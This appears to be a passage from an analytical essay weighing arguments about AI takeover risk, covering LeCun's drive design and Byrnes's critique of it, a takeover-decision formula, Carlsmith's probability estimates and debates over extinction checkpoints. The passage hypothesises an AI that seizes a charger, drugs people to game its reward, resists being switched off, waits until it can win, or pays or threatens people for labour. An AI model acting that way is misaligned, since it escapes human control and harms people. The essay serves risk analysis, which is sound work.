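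LeCun's most detailed plan for building drives into AI is *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a 2022 paper that outlines a brain-inspired AI design. Byrnes quotes and criticises it in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. The design includes an "Intrinsic Cost module", which continually calculates a single number for the agent's discomfort, and the agent tries to keep that number low over the long run. Engineers fix the module in advance, and neither learning nor outside interference can change it.

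The drives LeCun suggests for this module resemble human ones. A robot might feel something like pain when a force overloads its body, hunger when its battery runs low, and instinctive fear of dangerous surroundings. It might also be curious, enjoy human company and praise, and dislike human pain. LeCun's design would therefore give robots parts of a survival instinct, although he tells the public that AI will have none because it did not evolve. It would also give them social motives without a social history, which contradicts premise 2.

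Byrnes first objects to giving an AI drives like hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that wants a full battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to take control of the charger. Removing these drives would not solve the problem, because curiosity may be necessary for learning, and useful goals such as designing a better solar cell also give an AI reasons to seek control.

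His second objection is that the friendly drives might not make the AI friendly. LeCun's paper does not explain how to program them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether somebody is praising the robot and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the scores and put it in the module, where it would stay unchanged.

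A robot that seeks high scores from a network could get nearly perfect ones by keeping people on morphine and heroin until they thanked it deliriously. It could also make videos with strange textures that the network mistakenly scores very highly, and then resist anyone who tried to switch the videos off. Because the robot would search for whatever scored well, it would tend to discover the network's mistakes.

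Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may have had a better method in mind. LeCun could also say that a paper about a long-term vision has to leave most details for later. Byrnes answers that this detail should not be left for later. If biologists proposed to create a new intelligent species and wrote only a few vague sentences about whether it would care about people, he thinks they should stop until they had an answer. It seems fair to ask for one, at least before anyone builds a very capable system of this kind. But his criticism shows only that LeCun has not yet explained how the drives would work, not that no engineer could make them work.

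### Neither rivalry nor sympathy, or both

Suppose developers had to choose between an AI with neither rivalry nor sympathy and an AI with both. Carlsmith's account of when an AI would go rogue allows a rough comparison. He considers how satisfied the AI is with its best acceptable option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the act itself.

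Let G be how much more the AI values a successful takeover than its best acceptable option, F the cost of a failed attempt, I its inhibition against trying, and p its chance of success. It will make the attempt when

pG > (1 − p)F + I

The numbers in the table are invented, with F set at 4 throughout. They are based on the assumptions that rivalry doubles the appeal of power and that either sympathy for people or a trained refusal adds an inhibition of 1.5.

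| AI | G | I | Attempts a takeover if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither motive, only a short task to finish | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Neither motive, an open-ended goal | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Neither motive, an open-ended goal and a trained refusal | 1 | 1.5 | Never |
| Both motives, sympathy includes people | 2 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Both motives, sympathy excludes people | 2 | 0 | 67% |

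The AI with neither motive is the safer choice if its goals are modest or its refusals are reliable. It will not envy anyone or take revenge for an insult. It becomes more dangerous than the AI with both motives when it has an open-ended goal, no reliable refusal and a very good chance of winning, because then it has no reason to hold back. Such an AI might also behave perfectly until its odds improved, so its good record would be poor evidence of safety.

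An AI with both motives is more dangerous when its sympathy does not extend to people. That is a reasonable worry, since people who are kind within their own group have often been merciless to outsiders. An AI might come to regard other AIs as its group, particularly if people treated it as a servant or an enemy.

The formula also assumes that the AI weighs its chances calmly. An AI with something like human anger might lash out even when it was unlikely to succeed, so it could cause more trouble than the indifferent AI while both were still weak. But people would probably recognise the signs sooner, and a failed attack by a weak system would give developers a warning.

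Greater power could make either AI behave worse. It would raise the indifferent AI's chance of success above its threshold. In the AI with both motives, it might also weaken the inhibition, if the pessimistic side of Byrnes's debate is right that good behaviour depends partly on the possibility of getting caught. In that case, developers could not assume that the sympathy and pride that restrained an AI among equals would still restrain it once it no longer needed anyone's good opinion.

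## How much the argument lowers the risk of catastrophe

An AI catastrophe could happen in at least four ways. The argument from history applies directly to only one of them, an AI that acts on human-like drives.

| Route | Example | What the argument from history implies |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acts on human-like drives | An AI takes control because it fears death or enjoys ruling | Lower risk, if AI systems lack such drives |
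| An AI seeks power as a means | An AI takes control of computers and factories because they help with its task | Nothing directly, since power is useful for many goals |
| People misuse AI | A dictator uses AI to make a coup permanent, or a terrorist uses it to design a plague | Nothing, since the motives are human |
| People gradually lose influence | Companies and governments that leave decisions to AI outcompete those that don't | Nothing, since no AI has to want power |

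Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, divides the dangers differently in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He imagines a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, suddenly appearing, and asks what everyone else should worry about. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes his answers. The country might be hostile. Terrorists might get its help, or a dictator or company might use it to dominate the world. Even if it only traded peacefully, it could put huge numbers of people out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise societies. Only the danger of hostility depends on what the AI itself wants, and Amodei thinks hostility could have causes other than ambition. For example, an AI might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or conclude that humanity deserves to die.

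### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

The argument from history gives a reason to worry about misuse. If natural selection gave people a desire to dominate, they will still have it when they own powerful AI. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* accepts that AI may have no such desire but adds that "humans certainly do" and could bring it to their partnerships with machines. An AI whose only motive was obedience would not stop them. Amodei compares a population of such AIs to a country of mercenaries. Sympathy or shame may lead a human soldier to refuse to fire on a crowd, but a machine without those motives would need some other reason to refuse.

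Some critics argue that society should concentrate on human recklessness and malice, because an AI can threaten humanity only after people make mistakes, and preventing those mistakes would also prevent a takeover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that if every failure to foresee a danger counts as a human mistake, the claim is true of any technology and offers no guidance. People still have to study how a takeover could happen to learn which mistakes could lead to one.

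People could also lose control without anyone intending it. The Scientific American essay describes two hypothetical states run by AI, in which people no longer do any useful work. One state devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures, while the other spends less on its citizens and more on acquiring resources and improving its technology, so it becomes more powerful. It might take over its rival and eventually dispense with its own citizens. Like Hendrycks's account of competing companies, this scenario relies on selection among competitors, so it could happen whatever the AI systems feel.

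How quickly this would happen depends on how much supporting citizens slows growth. Suppose two states start with equal economies. If the one that neglects its people grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the neglectful state's economy will be about two and a half times as large after a century. If the other state grows by 9.9% instead, the gap will be only about 10%. A rich state might therefore be able to keep its people in comfort without falling far behind. But those people would depend on the systems that ran the state to keep supporting them, and would have little power over those systems. If that disempowerment became permanent, it would be a catastrophe even if nobody died.

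### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI gives a rough probability for each of six steps to an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, to estimate probabilities for the same steps. Carlsmith reports their estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

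| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what it could gain from power over people, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or persuasion | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI without unintended power-seeking than to build a flawed version that still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
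| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **All six multiplied together** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (late 2025), Carlsmith wrote that the technology being built by companies like Anthropic has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That figure is broader because it isn't limited to power-seeking or to the years before 2070.

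The first two probabilities are out of date. In 2021, capable AI agents and strong incentives to build them were predictions. Such agents now exist, and companies compete to build better ones. Setting both probabilities to 100% leaves

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099

or about 10%. This is not a forecast for 2026, because the other four numbers are old too. When Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build, he noted that 50 years was a long time in which to make progress. If the systems arrive decades early, researchers will have had less time, so 40% may be too low. On the other hand, language models have learned a great deal about human values from text, which might make the problem easier than he expected.

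Carlsmith also warns that people hesitate to give any single step a probability close to 100%, so an argument with many steps tends to produce a low total. A catastrophe could also happen without all six steps, and he would add a percentage point or two for that. But most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it, which may have pushed his numbers up.

### Adjusting the estimate

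Carlsmith's estimate covers AI systems that seek power for themselves, whether from human-like drives or as a means to something else. Let h be the share of that risk that comes from human-like drives, and let c be the probability that the argument from history is right and AI systems will lack those drives. If the argument is right, it removes the share h. If it is wrong, the risk stays as it was. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

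new risk = old risk × (1 − hc)

Nobody has measured h or c, so the values below are only illustrations. The last column starts from the 9.9% calculated above.

| Main reason for expecting AI to seek power | h | c | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any clever being wants to rule | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.3% |
| Language models learn human motives from text | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8.3% |
| Power helps with almost any goal | 0.3 | 0.7 | 7.8% |

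Someone who had assumed that any intelligent being wants to rule should cut their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by more than half because of this argument. Zador, LeCun and Pinker were mainly correcting that assumption.

The argument lowers the estimated risk much less for someone who expects AI to learn ambition from human writing. That person attributes a lot of the risk to human-like drives but has little reason to accept that only evolution and social life can produce them. Amodei seems closer to this position. A LessWrong post, also called *On the Adolescence of Technology*, quotes him as writing that models inherit "humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

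The argument does little to lower the risk estimate of someone who worries mainly about instrumental convergence. With h at 0.3, even complete certainty that AI will lack human-like drives would lower the estimate only from 9.9% to 6.9%. Carlsmith did not divide his estimate this way, but a low h probably fits his report best because it relies on power being useful.

These figures don't account for the possibility that an AI without sympathy or shame might be more ruthless when it seeks power as a means. If this raised the remaining risk by 30%, the 7.8% in the last row would go back up to about 10%, and the argument would have made almost no difference. But the AI would lack these restraints only if the argument were right, and applying the 30% only in that case gives 9.3%.

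If missing restraints multiply the remaining risk by m, the argument lowers the total only when (1 − h) × m is less than 1. The probability c affects the size of the change but not its direction. With h at 0.3, the argument raises the total if missing restraints increase the remaining risk by more than about 43%. With h at 0.8, they would have to multiply it by more than five. Whether the argument is reassuring at all therefore depends mostly on h. The shutdown tests in which models complied once their task was finished suggest a low h for those models, though later systems could differ.

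The adjustment also doesn't change the risks from misuse and gradual loss of influence. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that someone put those risks at another 10%. Lowering the power-seeking risk from 10% to 4% would lower the total from about 20% to about 14%, ignoring any overlap.

The starting estimate affects the result much more than any plausible choice of h and c in the table. With the first two steps set to 100%, the superforecasters' estimates give about 0.3%, roughly a thirtieth of Carlsmith's figure. When asked for the overall probability directly, the superforecasters said 1%, five times the product of their original answers.

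The superforecasters thought safe AI would be harder to build than Carlsmith did, but they gave only a 5% chance that a trillion-dollar failure would grow into permanent disempowerment, compared with his 40%. Their largest disagreement is over whether people could stop an AI that sought power. The argument from history has little bearing on that, because it concerns why an AI would seek power in the first place.

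Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions decades ahead. He also regards their 40% for the last step as largely an ethical judgment about how bad permanent disempowerment would be. If disempowerment itself counts as the catastrophe, that step is unnecessary, and the superforecasters' estimate rises from 0.3% to 0.7%, while Carlsmith's 9.9% barely changes.

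### Extinction and its warning signs

The history of extinctions gives one reason to expect people to stop an AI in time. In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. They write that one species drives another extinct by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the climate or habitat, and they argue that none of these applies to current AI.

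People supply AI with electricity, chips and buildings, so it does not compete with them for resources. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise this and want to keep people alive, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could treat people as superfluous only if machines had taken over everything from mining and shipping to building power stations and making chips. Richards and colleagues expect this to take a long time, partly because robotics advances more slowly than software. Each major step towards it would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene, as would giving an AI control of weapons of mass destruction.

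They accept that extinction is possible and support some research on preventing it, but they do not think it deserves the same priority as pandemics or nuclear war. Their argument doesn't depend on an AI's motives, so it could succeed even if AI had every human vice. Pinker's shorter version is that if a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer would be a threat, people should not build one.

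*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies by separating checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. Once it exists, it might make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it and hack into military networks, so it would not have to wait to be given resources or weapons. It could also keep copies of itself in many places and become so embedded in power grids and banking that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

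Checkpoints before that stage are more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. Models have surprised their developers with new abilities, and competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in AI development, no leading company paused.

The reply is strongest on coordination. Its account of what a superintelligence could do relies heavily on the definition of "superintelligence". Even an AI that hacked successfully would still need factories to replace broken chips, and until machines can run those factories, an AI that killed everybody would soon stop working. But an AI might get the human labour it needs without human consent. Carlsmith points out that it could pay people, threaten them or make them promises. Richards and colleagues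 suggest teaching people to resist manipulation, as companies already teach staff to resist fraudulent emails. That training would not stop a worker who knew the AI was paying and wanted the money.

An AI's dependence on people also protects them better against extinction than against disempowerment. A factory owner depends on the workers but can still decide what the factory makes. As long as an AI needed people, it would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to let them govern themselves.

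Warning signs help only if people act on them, and Carlsmith gives some reasons to hope they will. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. A series of increasingly serious AI failures might likewise lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. But AI could improve too quickly for this process to work, or a system with long-term aims might behave well until it could no longer be stopped. The steps towards an automated economy may also not look like warnings, because people would probably see a fully automated mine or port as a commercial success.

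Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that a large failure would grow into permanent disempowerment. If someone halved that estimate because of arguments of this kind, the overall risk would fall from 9.9% to 4.9%. That reduction is nearly as large as the one from the argument from history in its most favourable row of the table.

### Rivals that coexist

A related argument is that rivals with different goals often live alongside one another. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People could exterminate many kinds of jellyfish but find it easier to swim somewhere else, and they rarely think about plankton. A powerful AI might find people useful, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to destroy people, but also to get what it wanted without fighting them.

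The Scientific American essay adds that new forms of life do not always displace old ones. Bacteria survived the arrival of plants and animals, and some now live in animals' guts. The essay expresses the hope that machines, which do not need oxygen or organic food, might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people.

Svarc makes a similar point about conflict in *Defending Alignment*, replying to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Nation-states also come into serious conflict, but that alone does not show that they will destroy humanity, so anyone who predicts destruction should explain how the conflict would lead to it. Svarc is right, as is Thorstad, that the usefulness of power is too weak a premise to support such a prediction.

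But the number of peaceful relationships in nature is a poor guide to the risk of catastrophe. Most pairs of species hardly interact, and a count of living species leaves out those that have already disappeared. A better comparison is with species that lived where people wanted to farm or build. Farmers who clear a rainforest usually have nothing against its insects and orchids, but many species have vanished along with their habitat. Such losses don't require intelligence or motives. Richards and colleagues themselves mention that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian changed the atmosphere and may have helped to cause a mass extinction. The plants were not competing with most of the species that died out.

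These examples do not show that AI would do the same, because people can limit what it builds, whereas Devonian fish could not limit the spread of plants. But they show that indifference is safe only while the stronger party's activities leave the weaker one enough to live on. The hope about oxygen is less comforting than it sounds, because a machine that does not need clean air has no reason of its own to keep the air clean. Carlsmith lists indifference to food, water, air and a habitable climate among the ways AI could destroy people.
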